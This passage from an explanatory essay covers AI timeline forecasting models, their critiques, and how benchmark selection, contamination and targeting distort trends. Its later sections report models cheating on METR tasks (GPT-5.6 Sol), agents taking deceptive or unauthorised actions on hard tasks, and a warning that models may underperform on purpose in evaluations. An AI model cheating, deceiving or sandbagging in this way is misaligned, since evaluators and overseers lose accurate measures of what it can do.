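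Gaps missing from the table would lengthen the timeline instead. *Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection that people are bad at judging which abilities a job requires, so they keep discovering new gaps after AI has crossed the old ones. A reply there says that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from superhuman coding, but concedes that people once thought a machine that could master chess would have to be generally intelligent. The last row of the table is meant to cover such surprises. Lifland allowed 5.5 months for them and FutureSearch almost 15, and no data could show which estimate is closer until AI has crossed the other gaps.

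### Which time horizon is enough?

AI 2027's companion model, which has no list of gaps, starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. It extends the trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder, then adds a median of four months for cost and speed. The central doubling time is 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, a 45% chance that doublings would stay the same length, and a 10% chance that they would get longer.

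The two forecasters disagreed widely about the horizon needed. Lifland thought that an AI able to do projects that take the best engineers six months could probably automate a company's coding. But METR's tasks leave out much of what makes real projects hard, and the people METR timed were less expert and didn't know the code. To allow for this, he raised the requirement on METR's scale to 10 years, with an 80 percent interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic chose a month and a half. He pointed out that the people METR timed had a horizon of only about 90 minutes by the same measure, so AI might outperform humans at many coding tasks long before its horizon reached years.

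The table shows how long the trend takes to go from 15 minutes to each level, not counting any speedup from AI helping with research. A working year is 2,000 hours.

| Horizon required | Doublings | If each takes 4.5 months | If each takes 10% less than the last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 1,200 years (top of Lifland's interval) | 23.2 | 104 | 41 |

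Choosing Lifland's horizon over Jurkovic's moves the date by more than two years if the doubling time is constant, but by eight months if doubling times shrink. In the shrinking case, even a horizon of 1,200 years adds only another four months. For a forecaster who is confident that doubling times will shrink, even great uncertainty about the required horizon therefore makes little difference to the date.

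Lifland's adjustment from six months to ten years and his list of gaps both account for what the tests leave out. The adjustment adds 4.3 doublings, or 19 months at a constant pace. The gaps he lists, excluding longer tasks and cost and speed, add up to 17.6 months. The similarity suggests that he is consistent, but both figures depend on one person's judgment.

Lifland's median for the companion model was August 2027. A month after publication he changed both models, mainly to account for research getting harder as the easier improvements run out. This moved the companion model's median to February 2029 and the benchmarks-and-gaps median to March 2030.

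### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who writes online as titotal published a long critique of both models. The AI Futures Project answered it point by point late that year in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

One of titotal's main criticisms was of the curve with shrinking doubling times. Here, that curve reaches infinity after 45 months whatever the starting horizon, even if it is 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes.

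The reply was that a forecaster who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how hard a doubling is depends on how capable AI already is. That answers the nanosecond example, but the rate of shrinkage is no better known, and the date depends heavily on it. If each doubling took 5 percent less time than the last, rather than 10 percent less, reaching a ten-year horizon would take 51 months instead of 37.

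The project defended the curve mainly by arguing that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. It also argued that long tasks share the same skills. In hindsight, the project thought Lifland should have given faster-than-exponential growth a probability above 45 percent.

This is a good reason to expect the trend to bend upwards eventually, but not at horizons of minutes or hours. Lifland's intuitions, which he wrote down without checking what they implied for the forecast, suggested a late bend. His comparison of hours with weeks implied that each doubling gets about 7 percent easier, while his comparison of weeks with years implied 30 percent.

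titotal also ran the companion model backwards to see whether it matched the past. It fitted METR's older horizons poorly, and it implied that AI had once made research slower than having no AI at all. The project traced this mostly to a bug. The code interpolated m itself, when Lifland had meant to interpolate m − 1, the part of the speed that comes from AI. Halfway to a superhuman coder, m should have been 1.87, but the code made it 3.06. In the three-gap example, the same correction lengthens the wait from 12.6 months to 15.6.

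Fixing the bug delayed the companion model's median by nine months. The curve with shrinking doubling times then matched past horizons much better, though the project admitted this was partly luck, since nobody had checked the fit before publication. The corrections and Lifland's May changes, many of which came from another critic, Peter Johnson, together moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to about 30 percent.

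titotal objected that the forecasters behind the benchmarks-and-gaps model had guessed the ceiling of the RE-Bench curve and then overridden the curve's result. The project defended using judgment but basically agreed that the RE-Bench step served no purpose. It also accepted that Lifland's estimate for large codebases might be inconsistent with the rest of the model, because he assumed a three-month doubling time even in simulations where doubling times would be much shorter by then.

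The wider dispute is whether anyone should act on such a model. titotal wanted strong theory or a good fit to past data first. The project replied that people have to make decisions that depend on timelines anyway, such as whether to start law school, and that an explicit model together with intuition is better than intuition alone. The exchange supports the project on one point, because critics could find and measure a nine-month error only because the calculation was published. But the corrections also support titotal's warning against relying on the dates, since they moved the median by more than two years with hardly any new evidence about AI.

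### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both models with one, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model dropped RE-Bench and the separate gaps, but a user can still add a single gap on top of the required horizon.

The model's main milestone is an automated coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's whole coding staff. This milestone is easier to reach than a superhuman coder because the AI doesn't have to be 30 times faster. The model measures progress in effective compute, which counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. It estimates how the time horizon grows with effective compute, calculates how much the required horizon would take, and simulates when a company will have that much. The simulation includes computing power, staff and AI's growing help with research. After coding, the model follows the automation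 of "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments.

Using Lifland's median estimates and assuming that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last, the companion model put the arrival of a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new model put it in December 2031. About two years of this five-year shift came from expecting less help from AI before it can do all the coding. New estimates for the time-horizon trend and other inputs added about a year, and slower growth in computing power and staff added about another. Accounting for experiments' need for computing power as well as people added another year. Most of the shift therefore came from changes in how the model represents AI research, not from new benchmark results or a different view of how long a time horizon a superhuman coder needs.

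Lifland used the new model to get a median of late 2030 for the arrival of an automated coder. He then moved his forecast to mid-2032 to allow for errors in the model and shortages of training data. That forecast gives a 10 percent chance of mid-2027 or earlier and a 10 percent chance of 2085 or later. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, got a median of about 2029 and did not adjust it. When he assumed a constant doubling time and changed nothing else, the median moved to 2034.

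Kokotajlo was nervous about relying so much on time horizons. He didn't know whether an AI would need an 80% horizon of one month or 100 years to do the whole job, and he worried that METR would have to stop measuring horizons by 2027 because long tasks cost too much.

### A model without time horizons

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, presents a model that doesn't use time horizons and has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa objected that, in the larger model, changing a single parameter, the rate at which doublings get easier, could move the forecast date of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

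Kwa's model has no level at which AI can suddenly do the whole job. Instead, the share of AI research and development (R&D) that AI can do rises along a logistic curve:

f = σ(v(ln(CS) − ln E))

where

- f is the share of research tasks that AI can do;
- C is computing power;
- S is the efficiency of the algorithms, so CS is effective compute;
- E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks;
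- v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute;
- σ is the logistic function.

People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so their labour on each remaining task grows by a factor of 1/(1 − f). With half the tasks automated, they get through the rest twice as fast. At 99 percent it is a hundred times as fast. The algorithms then improve at the rate

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

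where

- S′ is the rate at which S rises;
- L is the amount of human labour;
- α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra computing power help;
- β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

Suppose AI could do half the tasks in January 2026 and 1/v is 3, near the middle of Kwa's range of 1.5 to 4.2. Reaching 99 percent would then take almost a million times as much effective compute. Kwa assumed that computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year and efficiency fivefold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. At that constant rate, AI would reach 99 percent in about 5.4 years, in mid-2031. The full model gave a median of 2032. In it, automation speeds up progress, while research getting harder and slower growth in computing power and staff after 2029 slow it down.

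Kwa made several assumptions that should push the date later, including that doublings don't get easier and that AI never automates quite everything. The result is also fairly stable. The median moves past 2036 only if automation rises unusually slowly with effective compute and improvements also get much harder to find. METR's note concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before then, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

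That conclusion is too strong for the evidence behind it. Kwa took the parameters from other timelines models and from asking around, and spent about 15 hours on the whole exercise. He estimated that AI could already do between 25 and 50 percent of tasks in January 2026. He also couldn't test the model on the past, because AI did very little of the work before 2025. Leaving out time horizons avoids the argument over what horizon is required, but a forecaster still has to judge how quickly more capable AI takes over real tasks.

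### From horizons to uplift

The AI Futures Project was also moving toward using uplift, meaning how much faster people work with AI. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) suggests that a reliable uplift trend would be a much better guide than METR's time-horizon trend. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead added uplift to the model, as they explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They relied less on time horizons because it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and because people disagreed strongly about how much successive doublings would shrink.

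In the simplest version of the new method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain over working without AI was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The gain is the speedup minus 1, so it has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in about May 2028.

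The endpoint matters much less here than it does with horizons. Using the full model's central figure of a 32-fold speedup instead of 20 adds less than four months. By comparison, the AI Futures Model's range of required horizons spans more than five doublings.

But the starting point is much less certain. Kokotajlo's lower bound for current uplift was 1.04, from a METR study that METR thought had underestimated it. Using that figure in the same calculation delays the result by two years, to spring 2030. Forecasts based on METR's horizons have nearly the opposite problem, because their starting point is measured but their endpoint is disputed.

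The third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the forecasters guessed how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder and worked out when the index would reach the corresponding score. This method too needs a threshold, and revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

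Kokotajlo found it striking that his forecasts based on horizons, uplift and revenue produced nearly the same date. A fourth check used the pace of events in the AI 2027 scenario. If events continued at 75 percent of that pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 percent it would arrive in early 2028. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one person chose the inputs to all of the methods. The three forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

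Halstead thought the model was overconfident, so he lowered its probability of an automated coder from 70 to 60 percent by January 2030 and from nearly 90 to 80 percent by January 2035. Kokotajlo's August forecast gave a 50 percent chance that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. In November, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts for that milestone to 2027, mainly because of METR's estimate of how much AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic.

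## How do selection, contamination and training for the test distort the trend?

Every forecasting method so far starts from published test results, which can be too high or too low for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities. The effect on a forecast depends mostly on whether the error stays the same size or grows over time.

### Constant errors and growing errors

If every published time horizon is k times the true one, the slope of the trend is still right, but the forecast date is log₂ k doubling times too early. The date is off by the same amount when models' horizon on the relevant work is k times shorter than the measured one. The error from inflated horizons cancels if the forecaster chose the required horizon by looking at what models with a given published horizon can do, because the required horizon is then too high by the same factor.

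Inflation that grows also makes the line too steep. The measured doubling time then follows from

1/d′ = 1/d + 1/g

where

- d′ is the measured doubling time;
- d is the true doubling time;
- g is the time the inflation takes to double.

If the true horizon doubles every 6 months and the inflation factor doubles every 24 months, the measured horizon doubles every 4.8 months. In the table, today's published figures are twice the true ones.

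| Doublings really needed | True wait | Forecast if the inflation stays at 2 | Forecast if the inflation keeps doubling every 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 24 months | 18 months | 14 months |
| 6 | 36 | 30 | 24 |
| 10 | 60 | 54 | 43 |

The constant error makes the forecast six months too early for every milestone. The growing error makes it about 10 months too early for the nearest milestone and 17 months for the most distant.

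For percentage scores, the same reasoning applies to logits, so an inflated score brings the forecast date forward by the error in logits divided by the yearly rise in logits. The conversions below use a rise of 0.79 logits a year, as in the earlier invented benchmark, where scores rose from 10 to 35 percent in two years.

### Selection of tasks

Benchmark designers prefer tasks that a program can check. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new mathematics contests, includes only a few that ask for proofs, because two people have to grade each proof by hand. But AI tends to be better at work that is easy to check. METR reported in mid-2026 that agents could complete easily checked software projects, even ones that would take experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at tasks that needed strategic judgment. A benchmark of checkable tasks therefore gives too high a starting point for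 forecasting AI progress on a job that includes both kinds of work. The slope may also be too steep, because companies can most easily train models on tasks with checkable answers.

Designers also choose tasks by difficulty. *MathArena* left out the Kangaroo contest because models had already saturated it. Some designers go further and remove the questions that current models get right. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's time-horizon paper under its earlier title, gives Humanity's Last Exam and the older test HellaSwag as examples.

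This kind of filtering makes AI appear to improve even when it doesn't. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. It gets about 200 right, the designer discards those, and the model's score on the remaining 800 is zero. If the same model takes the test again, it gets about 160 right, so its score rises from 0 to 20 percent. On a real exam the increase is smaller, because the model has no chance of answering some questions correctly. But the earliest scores are still too low, which makes the first part of the curve too steep. A forecaster can avoid this by leaving out the models that the designers used to filter the questions.

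Choosing questions to suit current models has a similar drawback. The best models soon surpassed the difficulty intended for *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, but its developers publish the difficulty of every question, so anyone can pick a new set for newer models. Changing the questions keeps the benchmark useful for comparing models, but it breaks the trend line.

### Selection of results

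The frontier consists of record scores, which usually reflect luck as well as ability. If ten equally capable models take a test and their errors are independent, the top score is on average about 1.5 standard errors above their true level. With 27 models, the gap is about 2 standard errors.

Real models tend to fail the same questions, which makes the effect smaller. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured it by repeatedly drawing smaller samples of a benchmark's tasks and ranking all the models on each sample. They calculated how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark, then scaled the result to the benchmark's real size. On SWE-bench Verified, where two systems shared the lead with 79.2 percent, they estimated that the top score was inflated by 0.9 points. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller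 than 0.9 points.

Many individual records may therefore be due to luck, but the effect on a forecast is small. At a score of 79 percent, 0.9 points of inflation equals less than a month of progress at the pace of the invented benchmark. Across 14 benchmarks, the inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. It shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. The error stays roughly constant as long as the number of tasks and the number of close competitors stay about the same.

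Developers can also distort the trend by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited Chatbot Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using data from about two million user votes. They found that a few companies could test versions privately without having to publish the ratings. Meta tested 27 private versions on the site before releasing its Llama 4 models.

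To see how much this could help, the team entered two identical copies of one of its own models, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The margin of error on each rating was about 20 points, so a company can gain 17 points from noise alone by publishing the higher rating. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, a gap that gives the stronger version an expected score of about 55 percent against the weaker one. Several members of the team work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but the experiment is simple and the result is what one would expect given the margins of error.

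The model on a leaderboard may also differ from the one that customers get. Sarma and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version specially tuned for conversational style. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. This is a particular problem for capability indices, which treat all the scores listed under a model's name as coming from one model. It also affects forecasts that use Arena ratings, including some by Pimpale and colleagues.

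Developers also choose how to prompt their models and which benchmarks to report. Sarma and colleagues say that independent testers often get much lower scores than developers do. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, leading developers have dropped both MMLU and the mathematics test MATH-500 from recent reports. If developers mostly report the tests on which a new model did well, a trend built from their reports will be too high. It will also be too steep if they have become more selective over time. Forecasters can reduce both problems by using scores from testers who run every model the same way.

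### Contamination

A model that has seen a benchmark's questions or answers in training can answer some questions from memory. This contamination usually makes a trend too steep. The first models to take a new benchmark are mostly uncontaminated, because their training usually ended before it appeared, while later models may have trained on web pages that discuss the answers.

Comparing a model's scores on old and new questions can reveal contamination. *MathArena* compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 exams of AIME, a well-known American high-school contest. Because one exam may be harder than the other, it used human results to adjust for difficulty. A model that matches a certain percentile of contestants on one exam should match about the same percentile on the other. Many models scored 10 to 20 percent above that expectation on the 2024 exam, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 percent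 above it. The differences were much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent contest.

Even a new contest can be partly contaminated. *MathArena* found similar versions of eight of the 2025 AIME problems online, though these were mostly easy problems and made little difference to the results.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.4 percent better on problems published before its training cutoff than on later ones. But only a fifth of the problems came after the cutoff, and the pattern varied between contests, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

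The gap is wider in programming. In 2025, leading agents scored over 60 percent on SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) tested agents on newer software issues, and the best agent solved 23 percent of issues from projects that SWE-bench also uses and 19 percent from other projects. It did worse on the other projects even though they were smaller and simpler, so familiarity with a project seems to help a little. Contamination probably explains only part of the gap between the benchmarks, because experts had removed many unclear and unfair tasks from Verified.

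### What became of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to two problems that bias scores in opposite directions.

Contamination is one source of distortion. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and all three could reproduce the original programmers' fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks in a 500-task benchmark. This proves that the models had seen some of the benchmark, but it doesn't show how many points they gained as a result. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth about six points, which gives a rough idea of how large the gain could be.

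The other reason is that many tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). Those 82 tasks make up 16 percent of the whole benchmark, so a model with no inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84 percent. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88 percent, and the best score was 80.9 percent. Epoch AI had estimated that 5 to 10 percent of tasks were faulty, so faulty tasks may explain more of that shortfall than its estimate suggested.

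OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which lasted about eight months. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed the benchmark's 731 public tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89. The most common faults were in the scoring software and in tests that checked for requirements missing from the instructions. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4 percent on the remaining 642 tasks, and the best score on a subset of 51 especially hard tasks was 98 percent. A forecaster following AI's progress in fixing software bugs has thus had to switch tests repeatedly, and scores on the repaired version aren't directly comparable with those on the original.

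### Is contamination getting worse?

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for contamination in four open base models, which have learned from a large body of text but have not been trained further to act as assistants. It let each model keep writing after answering a question and counted how often the model reproduced other questions from the same test with their answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 96 percent of the programming problems in HumanEval and 80 percent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. DeepSeek's model did it for 9 percent and less than 1 percent, respectively.

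The study then marked every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. Two of the other models fell by only about 1.5 points. This correction is too harsh on reproduced questions, since a model may be able to solve a problem it has memorised, but it misses memorised questions that the model didn't reproduce.

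In the same study, on 9 of 63 tasks from the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included rules that appear only in the hidden tests. For the older Kimi K3, this happened on 1 of 63. An error that grows like this between versions makes progress look faster than it is. But none of the models in the study sets the frontier, and two of the four base models showed almost no contamination, so the result doesn't show that contamination has distorted the frontier trend.

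Contamination also cannot explain most of the recent progress in mathematics. The best-known suspected case is FrontierMath. According to Sarma and colleagues, OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, and this became public only when OpenAI announced o3's results. *The Benchmark Trap* adds that OpenAI's promise not to train on them was only verbal. But access is not evidence that OpenAI trained on them, and AI has since solved hundreds of open problems for which no answers existed.

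### Benchmark targeting

A company can raise a model's score without using the actual test questions, by training it on similar problems or on the answer format the test expects. This training is legitimate, but the score may rise by more than the model's general ability does.

Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena. As that share rose from zero to 70 percent, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The models improved little on other tasks.

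Another way to detect targeting is to change familiar tasks slightly. MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 existing programming tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested models on both versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8 percent on the originals to 62.5 percent on the altered tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8 to 68.0 percent. At the pace of progress on the invented benchmark, those drops equal about 10 and 14 months. Some of the drop may have occurred because the alterations made the tasks harder.

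*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found a much smaller effect across many benchmarks. It used benchmarks created since 2024 to estimate models' capability twice, once from nine that at least one leading developer had reported and once from ten that none had. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, a difference that equals less than three months of progress and is not statistically significant. The comparison would miss targeting that also raised scores on the unreported benchmarks, and the data end in 2025. Still, the result suggests that combining many benchmarks greatly reduces the effect.

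Time horizons depend on fewer tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, and METR's original suite had only 14 tasks of that length. A company that trained for the topics of those tasks could have moved the trend, though this possibility isn't evidence that any company did so.

Companies tend to target a benchmark only after it becomes well known, so its later scores are more inflated than its early ones. Once every company prepares for the test as hard as it can, the inflation may level off at a constant error. An index that keeps adding new benchmarks is less exposed to this inflation.

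Whether training for the test makes a forecast wrong depends on the milestone. A model trained on thousands of programming problems gets better at programming, at least on problems of that kind. Someone forecasting an automated coder should count whatever part of the gain carries over to ordinary software work. The same gain is much weaker evidence about when an AI will be able to do most jobs.

### METR's public and private tasks

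METR keeps about 85 percent of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 private. It asks developers not to train on the public tasks, which include all five of the suite's RE-Bench research problems. If developers had trained on the public tasks anyway, models should have longer horizons on the full suite than on the private tasks alone.

METR found that leaving out the public tasks raised or lowered most models' 50% horizons by only 5 to 10 percent. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. That drop is about three-quarters of a doubling, or a little over three months of progress at 131 days per doubling.

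Nearly all of the drop came from the RE-Bench problems. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0 to 50 percent of its attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86 to 100 percent. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The RE-Bench problems involve optimisation, and Opus 4.6 is also good at other tasks of that kind. METR suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can matter, and both figures are within the model's wide confidence interval.

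That explanation is plausible, and the small changes for other models are evidence against widespread training on the public tasks. But the check can't detect training on similar problems, which would raise scores on both public and private tasks. METR also found that many recent models had somewhat shorter 80% horizons without the public tasks, so contamination may affect forecasts that use the 80% horizon a little more.

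### When a model cheats

METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model broke the rules of the task or exploited a fault in the test. In June 2026, this rule almost entirely determined the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model that METR had tested with its usual software.

| How METR scored the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
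| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest. At 131 days per doubling, the choice of scoring rule alone moves the starting point of a forecast by about 20 months. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

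The usual rule gives too low a figure if the model could have solved some of those tasks without cheating, and too high a figure if reviewers missed some of the cheating. Leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the usual rule put GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older.

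METR concluded from other benchmark scores provided by OpenAI and from the long-term trend that the model was probably not far beyond the best existing ones. That is reasonable for judging whether a model is dangerous, but a forecaster can't use the conclusion to check whether the trend has continued, because METR partly assumed that it had.

The problem affects more than one model. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 found that reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the runs that had counted as successes on tasks of more than eight hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Suppose a model appears to pass half the tasks of a certain length, but 16 percent of those passes are illegitimate. Its real success rate is then 42 percent and, with a β of 0.6, its true horizon is about 30 percent shorter than it appears, a difference equal to a little over two months of progress on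 the trend.

METR counts the cheating it detects as failure, so cheating inflates its time horizons only when reviewers miss it. How much they miss is unknown, but it could well be growing, because METR found that agents routinely resorted to deceptive or unauthorised actions on hard tasks, and the newest models get the longest and hardest tasks.

### Errors in the other direction

Several other problems make AI look less capable than it is, so a forecast based on the scores would give dates that are too late. One is the software testers use to run a model. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes METR for not testing models in Claude Code or Codex, the tools many programmers use to run them. Better software nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified, though nobody has shown that METR's horizons would rise by a similar amount. *What do model reports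 say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers' accounts of their chemistry and biology tests may give too little detail for readers to tell whether a model was performing at its best.

Limited budgets have a similar effect. For the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, *MathArena* had each model write 32 proofs of every problem and pick the best one itself. GPT-5 got 38 percent of the marks this way, and its 24 final answers cost more than $200. A judge who looked through some of the rejected proofs estimated that models would have scored below 10 percent without this selection. A tester who could afford only one attempt per problem would have reported a much lower score. If newer models make better use of a large budget than older ones did, a fixed budget makes the trend too flat.

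Faulty tasks also hold scores down, and repairing them can look like progress. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) corrected a test of office work and ran GPT-4 on both versions. GPT-4 scored 49 percent on the original and 57 percent on the corrected version, a gain that would take about five months at the pace of the invented benchmark. A forecaster who plotted old scores from the faulty version and new scores from the corrected one on the same trend line would mistake those eight points for AI progress. If nobody repairs the tasks, the faults matter most near the top of the scale, where they make progress seem to stall.

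Some evidence from outside the benchmarks also suggests that measured horizons can understate what agents can do. Cotra notes that by early 2026 agents had written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run), projects that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect and the goals were unusually well specified, but the agents did better than one would have expected from their horizons taken at face value.

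METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) warns that capable models may also perform badly on purpose in evaluations, and METR has improved the automated monitors it uses to catch this. If models held back more as they became more capable, measured progress would slow while real progress continued, and forecasters couldn't tell this from a real plateau by looking at the scores alone.

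## How uncertain is an extrapolated date?

An extrapolated date can be wrong because of errors in the data, or because the forecaster chose the wrong curve or the wrong milestone. When the measure is a time horizon, the uncertainty has five sources:

- The latest measurement, where the extrapolation starts, may be too high or too low.
- The estimated doubling time may be too long or too short.
- The true curve may bend where the forecaster drew a straight line.
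- The milestone may require a longer horizon or higher reliability than the forecaster assumed.
- Whatever drove the trend may run out, or something new may speed it up.

Published confidence intervals usually cover only errors in the measurement and the doubling time.

### From 12 hours to a working month

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Reaching 167 hours, METR's figure for a working month, would take log₂(167/12), or 3.8, doublings from there. At 131 days per doubling, that is 498 days, which gives June 2027. The same trend reaches 200 hours in July 2027.

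The table changes one input at a time. The intervals for the doubling time come from METR's Time Horizon 1.1, and the interval for the starting horizon is the one Cotra reports.

| Input | Date of a 167-hour horizon |
| --- | --- |
| 12 hours, doubling every 131 days | June 2027 |
| Doubling time anywhere in its 95% interval, 107 to 161 days | March to October 2027 |
| Long-run doubling time, 196 days | February 2028 |
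| Starting horizon anywhere in its 95% interval, 5.3 to 66 hours | End of July 2026 to November 2027 |

Uncertainty about the starting horizon covers 16 months, more than twice the range from the doubling time. If the two errors are independent, they combine as

e = √(a² + b²)

where

- e is the combined error in the date;
- a is the error from the starting horizon;
- b is the error from the doubling time.

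On the late side, a is 154 days and b is 114 days, so e is 192 days and the range ends in late December 2027. On the early side, a is 322 days and b is 91 days, so the range starts in mid-July 2026. The combined range is 17 months, about a month and a half wider than the range from the starting horizon alone, because squaring the errors makes the larger one account for most of the sum.

The error from the doubling time matters more for distant milestones, because it is the only error that grows with each doubling. In this example, the two ranges become equally wide after about nine doublings, when the horizon is nearly three working years.

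Later evidence has ruled out part of the range. By autumn 2026 the best models could complete tasks about a working week (40 hours) long. The line from 12 hours reaches 40 in September 2026, so it has been about right so far, although METR used different tasks for the later estimate. If Opus 4.6's true horizon had been 66 hours in February, the best models would have been well past a week by autumn.

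### Where the intervals come from

METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap, a method that estimates how much a result depends on which data happened to be collected. It treats the existing tasks as a stand-in for all the tasks METR might have written, and repeatedly draws new samples from them. METR's version has three levels:

1. Draw task families at random until there are as many as in the real suite. The suite has 79 families of similar tasks. Some will come up twice or more and others not at all.
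2. Within each drawn family, draw tasks in the same way.
3. Within each drawn task, draw the model's attempts in the same way.

The program then recalculates the horizon from the new sample. For the original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR did this 10,000 times and also refitted the trend line. The middle 95 percent of the results form the confidence interval.

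The program draws whole families because a model that solves one task in a family will often solve the others. If the program drew 20 similar tasks independently, it would count them as 20 separate pieces of evidence, and the interval would be too narrow.

The interval around a model's estimated horizon is much narrower when the suite has more long tasks. On the original suite, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval was 4.4 times its estimated horizon. Time Horizon 1.1 had about twice as many tasks of eight hours or more, and the upper end fell to 2.3 times the estimate.

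The doubling time has a much narrower interval, about 19 percent either way in METR's original study, because errors shared by all the models hardly change the slope of the trend.

However, the interval only measures how much the estimate would vary if METR wrote an entirely new set of tasks of the same kind. About two-thirds of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 came from the original suite, some of them revised, so the two estimates should have been closer than the interval suggests. But the new estimate of 131 days for models since 2023 was almost at the bottom of the original interval of 129 to 211 days. The bootstrap can't account for a change in the mix of tasks because it draws only from tasks already in the suite.

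### The trend line and the next model

An interval for the trend line is narrower than an interval for a future model, because individual models land above or below the line. For a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons, the standard errors are

line: s√(1/n + (x − x̄)²/S)

new model: s√(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/S)

where

- s is the typical distance of a model from the line;
- n is the number of models;
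- x is the date being forecast;
- x̄ is the average release date in the data;
- S is the sum of the squared distances of the release dates from their average.

The extra 1 in the formula for a new model represents that model's own distance from the line and, unlike the other terms, does not shrink with more data.

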